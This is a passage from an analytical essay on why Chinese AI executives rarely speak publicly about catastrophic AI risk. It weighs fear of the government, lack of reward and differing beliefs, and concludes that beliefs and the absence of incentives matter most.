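Fear of the government, lack of reward and different beliefs could each explain the executives' silence, but they have different implications.

| If executives are silent because | We would also expect |
|---|---|
| They fear the government | Alarm in private, and trouble for people who speak up |
| They gain nothing by warning | Warnings when officials ask for them, and few otherwise |
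| They don't expect a catastrophe | The same calm in private as in public |

Fear is the weakest of these as a general explanation. Professors, a DeepSeek researcher and President Xi have all warned about advanced AI in some form, and nobody is known to have suffered for it. If fear had been the main obstacle, Xi's speech should have removed much of it, because executives could now quote him. Yet there is no sign that Chinese chief executives have become noticeably more outspoken since July. Five months is a short time, though, and Xi said only that people should stay in control. An executive who warned that a particular company might lose control would be going much further.

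Even a small perceived risk can keep an executive quiet if he has nothing to gain by speaking. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $5 billion and thinks a speech about extinction has a one in a thousand chance of causing trouble that would halve their value. His expected loss is $2.5 million. An American founder might accept that if the speech helped her recruit a few worried researchers, but a Chinese founder who expects nothing in return will avoid the subject.

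There is good evidence that Chinese executives have little to gain from warning about their own products. The government does little to reward such warnings, and worried researchers make up a much smaller share of the talent market than in San Francisco. Graylin also found that foreign proposals to cooperate against loss of control were unlikely to interest Chinese regulators, who were more receptive to proposals to stop criminals from misusing AI. The 2024 commitments fit this explanation well, since executives made safety promises once they had something to gain from joining in.

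Different beliefs probably matter too, given how Graylin's contacts and H described the industry and how calmly Liang spoke of self-improving AI. But Liang was asking investors for money, and a cautious engineer might not tell Graylin, a foreign visitor, everything. Beliefs also depend partly on what people hear, so someone who rarely hears colleagues worry about extinction is less likely to worry about it.

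Chinese executives therefore most likely stay silent because they hold different beliefs and aren't rewarded for speaking, with fear adding a little to the silence. Fear probably affects what they say about the government more than what they say about AI. A Chinese executive who demanded that Beijing halt a training run would take a much greater risk than Chen Deli did.

This judgement could easily change, because the most useful evidence is missing. A lawsuit made OpenAI's internal emails public, and nothing similar exists for a Chinese lab. No propaganda department has published its instructions on how companies should discuss AGI, if it has given any. It would also help to know what Chinese executives and senior researchers say about extinction after they move abroad, where Beijing has less power over them and more of their colleagues are worried. The travel curbs will make such people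 harder to find.
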